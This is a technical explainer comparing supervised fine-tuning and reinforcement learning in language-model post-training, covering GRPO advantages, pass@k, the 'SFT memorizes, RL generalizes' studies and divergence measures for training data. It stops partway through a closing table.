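# How differences between supervised fine-tuning data and reinforcement-learning data shape post-training results

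## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each learn from

During pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then adapt the model to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or operate software. This later stage is called post-training, and its two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

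Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs prompts, each paired with a finished response. Training raises the probability that the model gives those responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts and a way to score responses. The model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

Several experiments have found that models trained with RL do better than models trained with SFT on tasks unlike the ones in training. But the two models in such an experiment usually learned from different text, even when the researchers started from the same list of problems, so the gap might come entirely from that difference rather than from the RL algorithm.

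### The two objectives

Both methods treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. SFT minimizes this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of prompts and responses, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Lowering the loss means raising the log-probability of the response tokens in $D$. The formula has no term for quality, so every response in the dataset is a training target, whether or not it is good.

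RL maximizes a different quantity, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write in essentially this form:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $D$ supplies only prompts. The reward $r(x,y)$ scores the response. In most experiments on reasoning, an automatic check of the final answer sets the reward to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before RL, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

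KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log\,(p(y)/q(y))$ over responses sampled from $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping them usually changes its value. For example, if $p$ splits its probability 50–50 between two responses and $q$ splits it 90–10, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.51 and $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.37. The RL penalty puts the trained model first, whereas minimizing $L_{\text{SFT}}$ amounts to minimizing the KL divergence with the data distribution first and the model second. Some RL recipes omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does so on the grounds that training for long reasoning moves the model far from its starting point anyway.

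The most important difference here is the source of $y$, shown in the subscripts. It comes from $D$ in the SFT loss and from $\pi_\theta$, the model under training, in the RL objective.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares the gradients of the two methods. Both move the model's parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes a given response more probable. SFT gives every dataset response a weight of 1, and RL gives every sampled response a weight equal to its reward. The survey also rewrites SFT as a special case of RL, in which the dataset response earns a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and every other response earns zero. If the model gives the dataset response a probability of one in a million, the implied reward for sampling it is a million. This is an algebraic identity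 and doesn't change how SFT behaves, but it helps separate the source of the responses from the weight on each one, since a comparison of SFT with RL normally changes both.

### How GRPO weights a response

Most of the recent comparisons use an RL algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts. A checker or a reward model scores them. GRPO then turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

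$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage. A positive one pushes the rollout's probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

In a group of eight rollouts with three correct, the rewards are three ones and five zeros, so the mean is 0.375 and the population standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.375)/0.484$, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets about −0.77. Software that uses the sample standard deviation instead gives about +1.21 and −0.72. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

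| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A lone success on a hard prompt therefore gets more than twice the weight of a success in an evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this bias to dividing by the standard deviation. When nearly all the answers get the same reward, the deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. But the total size of the advantages across the group is still largest at an even split.

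GRPO often takes several update steps on one batch of rollouts, so by the later steps the model differs slightly from the version that generated them. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies the advantage by an importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1. *DAPO* gives the example of a token sampled with a probability of 0.01. With the common clip setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in that probability above 0.012.

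### Five differences on the same prompts

Even when SFT and GRPO use the same prompts, their training data differ in who wrote the responses, how many responses each prompt has, whether failed responses are used, which prompts produce a gradient, and whether the data change as the model changes.

Data are on-policy if the responses come from the model as it currently is, and off-policy if they come from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model. RL data are on-policy or very close to it. (*DAPO* takes 16 updates per batch of rollouts, so the later updates use responses from a slightly older version of the model.) SFT data can come from people or, very often now, from a stronger model. Hou and colleagues, for example, train Qwen2.5-7B and by default use a larger model, Qwen3-14B, to write the SFT responses. SFT data can also come from the model being trained. In rejection-sampling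 fine-tuning (RFT), researchers sample responses from a model, keep the ones that a checker marks correct, and run SFT on those. Researchers comparing SFT with RL can therefore choose where the SFT responses come from, but standard RL has to use the model's own.

RL usually trains on more responses per prompt than SFT does. This matters when a problem can be solved in several ways, because a single response shows only one of them. Hou and colleagues' RL run generated 8 rollouts for each prompt, while their basic SFT set had one correct response, and they report that matching the data can close the gap between the two methods. Other RL runs use even more responses per prompt, with 16 in *DAPO* and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

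RL also learns from wrong answers. In the group with three correct rollouts, it pushes the five wrong ones down with about the same total weight as it pushes the three correct ones up ($5 \times 0.77$ against $3 \times 1.29$). Ordinary SFT on correct answers lowers the probability of other responses only because probabilities sum to one, and no term in its loss targets the model's particular mistakes. Adding wrong answers to the SFT data wouldn't help, because SFT would make them more probable.

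GRPO also filters prompts in effect, because the reward contributes no gradient when all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with every rollout correct kept rising during training, so it samples extra prompts and discards those with an accuracy of 0 or 1. The share of prompts that give no gradient through the reward can be large from the start. In *Rufus-Air*, a post-training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran their model 8 times on each candidate question for a web-search task. The model never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half would have provided no gradient through the reward. In SFT, by contrast, any response that the model does not already produce with near certainty gives a gradient, even if the problem is far beyond what the model can solve by itself. *Why Does RL Generalize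 Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats this kind of selection as a possible explanation of the generalization gap and filters the SFT data to try to close it.

The chance of finding at least one success among $k$ sampled responses has a name, pass@k, and the field uses it to measure both models and the difficulty of prompts. The standard estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Sample $n$ responses, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

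$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ are all wrong, and a benchmark score averages the result over prompts. With 3 correct out of 8, pass@1 is 0.375 and pass@4 is $1 - 5/70$, about 0.93. The simpler formula, $1 - (1 - 0.375)^4$, gives 0.85, and the 2021 paper shows that its estimates are consistently too low. The estimate from the fraction assumes the $n$ responses are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out.

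A low pass@k can keep RL from working at all. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact movie quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned the task, while a smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned it. With eight samples per group, about 25% of the first model's groups and 4% of the second's would contain at least one success. This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. Clay and colleagues also found that a reward with partial credit can teach a model behavior it almost never showed before. SFT doesn't require the model to succeed first, because the dataset supplies the answer.

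An SFT dataset stays fixed as the model changes, while in RL the model generates new data at every step. *DeepSeekMath* provides a fairly clean test of this difference by comparing RFT, which samples all its responses once from the starting model, with an online version that samples them from the model as it trains. Both keep only correct answers and use the SFT loss. They performed about equally early in training, when the model was still close to its starting point, but the online version did clearly better later on both benchmarks. So at least one benefit associated with RL appeared without negative advantages or group-relative weights. The test covers only mathematics problems and one 1.3-billion-parameter model, so it is limited evidence for other tasks and models.

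Sampling new responses during training also changes which prompts the model learns from. In the reasoning stage of *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues keep only prompts whose average reward in the current batch is above 0 and at most 0.8. As the model improves, it starts training on prompts it used to fail every time and stops training on those it has mastered, so nobody has to schedule the difficulty by hand.

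### When the prompts differ too

All of this assumes a shared list of prompts. In production pipelines there usually isn't one, because RL can use only prompts that come with a means of scoring the answer. *Rufus-Air* gives an idea of the scale. Chang and colleagues started from a public base model with 106 billion parameters and ran one SFT stage followed by seven RL stages. The SFT set held 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets, with 27.0 billion tokens that counted toward the loss. Other models had written many of the responses, among them DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The RL prompt sets were far smaller:

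| RL stage in *Rufus-Air* | Prompts in the set | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 121,161 | Automatic answer checks |
| Coding | 29,405 | Unit tests |
| Instruction following | about 27,000 | Lists of requirements, which code or a model checks |
| General agent | about 2,000 | Check of the environment's final state |
| Coding agent | about 4,000 | Tests run in a sandbox |
| Search agent | about 2,200 | A model as judge |
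| Open-ended quality | 75,815 | A learned reward model |

That adds up to about 262,000 prompts, or one for every 34 SFT samples, but the RL stages used fewer than that. Judging by the batch sizes Chang and colleagues report, the coding stage used only about 3,600 prompts, an eighth of its set, before the checkpoint they kept. It sampled 64 responses to each, or about 230,000 in all. The search stage used 1,280 prompts in its 40 steps. RL in this pipeline therefore samples many responses to each prompt in a small, heavily filtered set, whereas SFT covers a much wider range of prompts with few responses to each.

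The imbalance is acceptable in *Rufus-Air* because the stages run in sequence and do different jobs, but it would seriously undermine a comparison of SFT and RL. If one model had trained with SFT on the 9 million samples and another with RL on the reasoning prompts, a difference between them on a new test could come from the data's subject matter or difficulty as easily as from the training method.

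### The claim that later work tests

The best-known evidence for a gap between SFT and RL comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The title became a slogan, and much of the later work on SFT data tests whether the claim is true.

The experiments used two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game designed for the study, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values, each exactly once, into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The second task, V-IRL, is street navigation. The model trained with compass directions ("north", "southwest") on 1,000 routes in New York City and had to give relative ones ("left", "slightly right") in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images. In the image versions, the model was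 also tested on red suits after training on black ones in GeneralPoints, and on routes in cities around the world in V-IRL.

Both methods started from the same checkpoint, the vision-language model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after some initial SFT. One copy continued with SFT on prompts paired with an expert's optimal answers. The other trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates its baseline with a second network. In the RL runs, a verifier scored each attempt and reported any failure to the model in text. The model could then try again, up to five times in GeneralPoints and twice in V-IRL.

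| Test (scores in %) | Shared start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text, new card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images, new card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| GeneralPoints, images, new suit color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| V-IRL, images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

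In all six tests, RL scored above the shared starting point and SFT scored below it, but the size of the changes varied a lot. RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points on new card values. The new-cities test has just 18 routes, so its percentages correspond to 3 routes for the starting point, 14 for RL and 2 for SFT. SFT's drop on V-IRL, from 80.8 to 1.3, is the most striking result and the hardest to attribute to noise.

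Chu and colleagues gave SFT and RL equal computation in the tests of new rules, including the computation RL used to generate rollouts. By their formula, SFT trained on roughly three times as many tokens as RL, so a shortage of training tokens cannot explain why its performance fell. Both methods also trained on only one version of the rules. However, SFT trained on perfect first answers, while RL trained on the model's own attempts, mistakes and corrections, along with the verifier's messages. The GeneralPoints test used the same format as the RL training, with several tries and feedback in between, which the SFT data did not contain.

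Some evidence suggests that this content mattered to RL's result. In the text version of GeneralPoints, with computation held equal, RL gained 5.99 points on the new card values when the model had ten tries per problem and 0.48 points when it had one. This difference may help explain why RL improved, but it doesn't explain why SFT got worse.

Chu and colleagues checked whether the data explained SFT's failure by repeating SFT on the text version of GeneralPoints with imperfect trajectories, in which the prompts included earlier errors and the verifier's replies. Performance on the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from the nature of SFT rather than from the data. The result rules out the simplest data explanation, that SFT failed only because its training examples contained no mistakes or verifier messages. But the check covered one task and still used a fixed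 dataset. It did not test SFT on fresh responses from the model itself, with the same number of responses per prompt and the same selection of prompts as RL.

Later results suggest that the conclusion is too strong. Besides Hou and colleagues' finding on matched data, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that SFT on long reasoning can carry over to other domains, depending on the optimization, the training data and the base model. Chu and colleagues still found a real gap between an RL run and an SFT run, but the two runs learned from different material, so the gap may come from the data rather than the training method.

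## Measuring how far apart two training sets are

To find out whether data could explain a gap like the one Chu and colleagues found, a researcher first has to measure how different the SFT and RL data were. The SFT data are easy to obtain because they are already stored in a file, but the RL data are available only if the training run saved its rollouts. It should save them from several points in training, since the model may write quite different responses at the end than at the start.

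Two training sets can differ in their prompts, their responses, the policies that generated the responses, or the partial responses the model has to continue. They can be close on one of these and far apart on another, so each needs its own measure.

### Prompts

The simplest check is overlap. If $A$ is the set of RL prompts and $B$ the set of SFT prompts, the Jaccard index is $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, which runs from 0 to 1. It works badly when the sets differ a lot in size. *Rufus-Air* has 9.01 million SFT samples and 121,161 reasoning prompts for RL. If each SFT sample had its own prompt and the SFT set included every one of those RL prompts, the index would still be only about 0.013. The share of RL prompts that also appear in the SFT set, $|A\cap B|/|A|$, would be 1, so it is the more useful measure here. Both take very little compute. Exact matching misses a problem that appears in one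 set with different wording or different numbers, though searching for shared runs of words catches some of these.

Comparing the topic mix means sorting the prompts into categories, which a language model can do with one call per prompt. If $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the shares of category $c$ in the two sets, the total variation distance is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |a_c - b_c|$. This is the share of one set that would have to change category to match the other. A set with 60% algebra and 40% geometry is 0.3 away from one with 30% algebra and 70% geometry. If algebra and geometry were merged into a single "mathematics" category, the distance would be zero, so the result depends heavily on how the categories are chosen.

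Embeddings avoid fixed categories. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, with similar texts close together. The distance between the two average vectors is a quick summary, but very different sets can have the same average. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the sets more fully:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two vectors from the first set, $b$ and $b'$ are two from the second, and $k$ is a similarity score such as $\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. If the sets have the same distribution, prompts are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. The calculation compares all pairs, so using a sample of a few thousand prompts keeps it fast. MMD has no natural unit, but splitting one of the sets at random and measuring the distance between the halves shows how large a value chance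 alone would produce.

To compare difficulty, which none of these measures captures, the researcher samples $n$ responses per prompt from the base model, counts the $c$ correct ones and compares the distribution of $c/n$ in the two sets. This takes far more compute than the other checks. With 10,000 prompts, 8 responses each and 2,000 tokens per response, the model generates 160 million tokens. The estimates for single prompts are also rough. A prompt that the model solves 10% of the time will fail all eight tries about 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), so it often looks the same as an impossible one. A pass rate also applies only to the model, prompt format and sampling temperature used to measure it.

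### Response length and log-probability

Length is the easiest property of a response to measure, and researchers should report its distribution as well as its average. It affects training directly because the SFT loss sums over tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. Two training sets can have the same length distribution and still differ in content.

The usual measure of how familiar a response is to a model is its average surprisal, the negative log-probability per token under the model that is about to train on it:

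$$s(y\mid x) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response $y$. With natural logarithms, $s$ is measured in nats. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^s$. Computing $s$ takes one forward pass and no generation, because the response is already given.

An average over a dataset can weight every token equally or every response equally. If a 100-token response has a mean surprisal per token of 1.0 and a 10,000-token response has one of 0.3, the average is 0.65 by response and about 0.31 by token. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which compares the log-probabilities that two models give to the same recorded tokens, weights every token equally. It also reports how often the gap between the models passes set thresholds, which helps show whether a few tokens account for most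 of it.

The surprisal of a text depends on the model scoring it as well as on the text itself. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), summaries written by Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 19.3 under a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9.7 under one with 8 billion from the same family. A dataset's distance from a model therefore has to be measured using the model that will be trained on it.

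Surprisal is also not a true distance, even for a single model. As *ThinkSafe* (2026) sets out, the expected surprisal of a whole response splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)] = H(q) + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

$q$ is the policy that wrote the data, and $H(q)$ is its entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. A policy that always writes in the same way has low entropy, which lowers the surprisal of its data. For safety data on Qwen3-1.7B, *ThinkSafe* reports a perplexity of 1.55 for responses the model generated itself and 7.35 for a set from a teacher. The gap is about 1.56 nats per token, but some of it may come from a difference in entropy. The base model's own rollouts on the same prompts are a helpful reference point because their KL term is zero.

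An average also mixes tokens that matter for the task with tokens that don't. nrehiew's blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes an analysis in which stylistic words such as "wait" could have a higher KL per token than mathematical words such as "exponent". Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, found something similar in recordings of software agents, where the tokens to which the base model gave low probability included both stylistic habits and important decisions. So high surprisal might mean that the data contain new skills, or only that the author prefers different words.

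### KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence

If the SFT data was written by a model whose probabilities are available, the researcher can measure KL divergence directly, in either order. $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$ averages over that model's responses, and $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,q)$ averages over the base model's. If people wrote the data, their probabilities are unknown, so the researcher has to use surprisal instead.

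Suppose a problem has two solution methods and the author uses each half the time. The base model uses the second method either 1% of the time or never.

| Base model's use of the second method | KL, author first | KL, base first | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |

With the author first, KL divergence is very sensitive to behavior in the data that the base model lacks, so it suits measuring how much new behavior SFT would have to teach. With the base model first, KL is sensitive to behavior that the base model has and the author lacks, such as the base model's usual mistakes.

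Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats the two policies alike:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, which makes it stable. Over whole responses, however, it is usually close to that limit, because small differences per token make two models easy to tell apart after a couple of thousand tokens. It is more practical to compare the models' predictions one token at a time.

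Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, did this for models before and after training, on fixed partial responses. On mathematics, which was the training task, Qwen2.5-7B moved by 0.077 nats after SFT and 0.041 after RL. On seven other benchmarks it moved by 0.026 and 0.0034. SFT had therefore moved the model about twice as far as RL on mathematics, and nearly eight times as far elsewhere. Anyone who measured only the training task would have missed most of the difference. (The two runs had different data, so these figures describe the gap without explaining it.)

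Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so estimates of KL rely on samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compare several estimators. For $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the plain Monte Carlo estimator samples $M$ responses from $p$ and averages the log-ratio:

$$\widehat{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(y^{(m)})}{q(y^{(m)})}$$

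Averaging $\log(p/q)$ over responses sampled from $p$ gives the correct KL on average, but with few samples the estimate can be negative, which a true KL never is. A popular alternative, often called k3, averages $\log(p/q) + q/p - 1$, which is never negative. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator also samples responses from $p$, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token.

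Amini and colleagues tested these on a GPT-2 model before and after they tuned it to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, over 512 prompts, the results were:

| Estimator | Mean estimate (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 |

On these figures, the Monte Carlo estimator needs about twice as many samples as the Rao–Blackwellized one for the same precision. k3 did badly because of responses, mostly negative reviews, that the original model wrote often and the tuned model almost never wrote. For those responses, the ratio $q/p$ is very large. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator needs little extra computation, because the models compute the full next-token distribution anyway, but it does need access to that distribution. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 2,000-token response involves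 300 million probabilities per model.

The samples also have to come from the right policy. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution that the caller passes as the sampling distribution. On other tokens, it is still a nonnegative measure of difference, but it doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. It is easy to make this mistake with SFT data by running k3 between the base and fine-tuned models on text from the dataset, which neither model generated.

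### Importance ratios and effective sample size

Sometimes a researcher has responses from one policy and wants to know what another would have done on average. Importance ratios make this possible in principle. For responses from $q$ and any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[w(y)\,f(y)],\qquad w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\exp\Big(\sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\Big)$$

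This requires $q$ to assign nonzero probability to every response $p$ could produce. Amini and colleagues use the same identity to estimate the current model's KL from responses that a slightly older version generated.

Because the log-ratios add up, small differences per token become very large over a long response. If the log-ratios average −0.05 per token, $p$ gives a typical token about 95% of the probability that $q$ gives it, which is well inside GRPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. But over 2,000 tokens they sum to −100, so the response's weight is $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$. Another response of the same length with an average of −0.04 gets a weight of $e^{-80}$, which is about 485 million times larger, so a weighted average of the two depends almost entirely on the second response.

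This is why raw weights for whole sequences fail on long responses, and why training methods clip. GRPO applies and clips a separate ratio for each token, so the log-ratios don't accumulate over a whole response. A single token can still have an extreme weight, because the clip doesn't limit ratios above the range when the advantage is negative. This approach also introduces bias, because the clipped average no longer equals the average under $p$, and a ratio for one token doesn't correct for how likely $p$ was to produce the text before it. Some methods also use such ratios to reweight SFT data, where the same tradeoff between extreme weights and bias applies.

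The effective sample size shows how bad the problem is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If five responses have weights 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the weights sum to 14 and their squares sum to 104. So $n_{\text{eff}} = 14^2/104$, or about 1.9 useful samples out of 5. With equal weights it would be 5, and if the largest weight were 100 it would be about 1.1. The calculation takes almost no extra computation once the log-probabilities are available.

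A high $n_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't prove that the sample is adequate. If most responses from $p$ are of a kind that never appeared in the sample from $q$, the five weights might all be 0.01, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ would still be 5, its maximum. The mean weight helps detect this problem. Its expected value is 1, so a mean of 0.01 suggests that the sample has missed most of $p$'s probability mass.

### States

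A language model predicts each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, calls this combination a state and argues that the states a model trains on matter as much as the form of the training signal. SFT trains on states from the dataset, while RL trains on states the model reached itself. For example, if the model makes an algebra mistake in line three, RL trains it on what comes after the mistake, but an SFT dataset of perfect solutions contains no such state.

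The distribution of states that a policy visits is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s\}\Big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the response and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the state at position $t$ is $s$. To estimate it, a researcher samples responses, cuts them off at various points and collects the prefixes. Long prefixes almost never repeat exactly, so comparing two sets of them requires embeddings and a distance such as MMD. The extra cost is small if the rollouts already exist. The result depends on the embedding, which may not register that a single wrong digit has made a solution hopeless.

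KL depends on which states the first policy visits. Amini and colleagues restate a theorem that $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ equals the sum, over all prefixes, of the probability that $p$ reaches the prefix times the KL between the next-token distributions there. KL with the data's author first therefore weights states by how likely the author is to reach them, and KL with the base model first weights them by how likely the base model is to reach them. Xu and colleagues' measurements use fixed prefixes that come from neither policy in particular, which allows many models to be compared on equal terms but gives a different quantity.

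Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked how well it kept its scores on TruthfulQA and part of MMLU, two tests of other knowledge. The study used SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the start of a response and a teacher model shows how to continue. One teacher came from a mild SFT run in the same study, and the other came from a "stress" SFT run with settings chosen to provoke forgetting. The base model scored 0.448 on GSM8K.

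| Run | Who produces the training states | GSM8K | Share of other scores kept | Drift (MMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | Dataset | 0.512 | 1.00 | 0.00956 |
| Stress SFT | Dataset | 0.420 | 0.83 | 0.01093 |
| Distillation from mild SFT | Model itself | 0.512 | 0.98 | 0.01470 |
| Distillation from stress SFT | Model itself | 0.466 | 0.95 | 0.01092 |
| RL | Model itself | 0.472 | 0.99 | 0.01098 |

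Drift is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between prefixes from the base model and prefixes from the trained one. It didn't explain forgetting, although Nie had expected it to. Stress SFT and distillation from the model it damaged drifted almost the same distance, but one kept 83% of its other scores and the other kept 95%. The run with the most drift kept 98%. Nie concludes that the source of the training states matters beyond the amount of drift.

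The student surpassed its damaged teacher on all three tests, which is hard to explain if training simply copies the teacher. But the evidence for states as the cause is fairly weak. Mild SFT also used dataset states, yet it forgot nothing and beat RL on GSM8K, so the stress run's harsh settings may explain its losses better than its states do. The drift measure compares the models' outputs after training. Measuring the distance between the states in each training set and the states that the base model visits would test the idea more directly, but the study doesn't report this. The study also covers only one small model, and its embedding uses only simple features of the words.

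### Policy-label divergence and a bound on score changes

The measures so far compare fixed things, but during SFT the model moves while the labels stay where they are. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, propose tracking this with policy-label divergence (PLD):

$$\text{PLD}(\theta_t; q) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

$q$ is the distribution of labels, meaning the target responses, and $\pi_{\theta_t}$ is the model at step $t$. With one reference response per prompt, PLD reduces to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that response. Khan and colleagues therefore estimate it with the NLL on held-out examples, at the cost of a forward pass for each example at each checkpoint. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH dataset and followed its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions:

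| Step | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) | Held-out NLL | Training NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9 | 48.1 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 59.1 | 52.5 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 49.5 | 61.2 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 45.2 | 62.4 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Khan and colleagues interpret the rise in held-out NLL after step 1,000 as growing mismatch between the model and its labels, which they consider a major cause of forgetting. The timing doesn't fit very well, because about two thirds of the drop on ARC-Challenge came in the first 1,000 steps, while held-out NLL was still falling. The later rise could also be ordinary overfitting. They also note that PLD isn't comparable between SFT and RL, since RL has no fixed labels, so they use it only to compare versions of SFT.

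The proposed remedy is Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (TMS), which saves ten checkpoints from a normal SFT run and samples a response from each for every prompt. A fresh copy of the starting model then trains on a mixture of these responses and the original labels, with the labels used a quarter of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TMS reached 62.8% on MATH and 65.4% on ARC-Challenge, close to GRPO's 63.5% and 66.7%. Standard SFT reached 62.4% and 42.3%. TMS needs no reward, but it requires a complete SFT run before the fresh copy can be trained.

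Khan and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a test score can change:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f_x(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[f_x(y)]\,\Big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)}\Big]$$

The result assumes that the score $f_x(y)$ lies between 0 and 1 and that the prompts $x$ come from one fixed test distribution. For a single prompt, the change in expected score is the sum of $f_x(y)$ times the change in each response's probability. Since $f_x$ is at most 1, this sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, and averaging over prompts gives the result.

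The bound is correct but rarely informative. A score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, and the right-hand side reaches 1 when the KL for a whole response is only 0.5 nats, which averages 0.00025 nats per token over 2,000 tokens. (A tighter argument removes a factor of two and moves that point to 2 nats.) The film-review model above had already moved 6.76 nats. The bound also requires the KL on the prompts of the test in question, so a KL measured on the training task can't be used this way to limit score changes on other tests. Although a tiny KL guarantees a stable score, a large one doesn't imply that anything got worse.

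### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two runs share problems and subjects? | Overlap, topic mix, embedding distance | The two lists of prompts |
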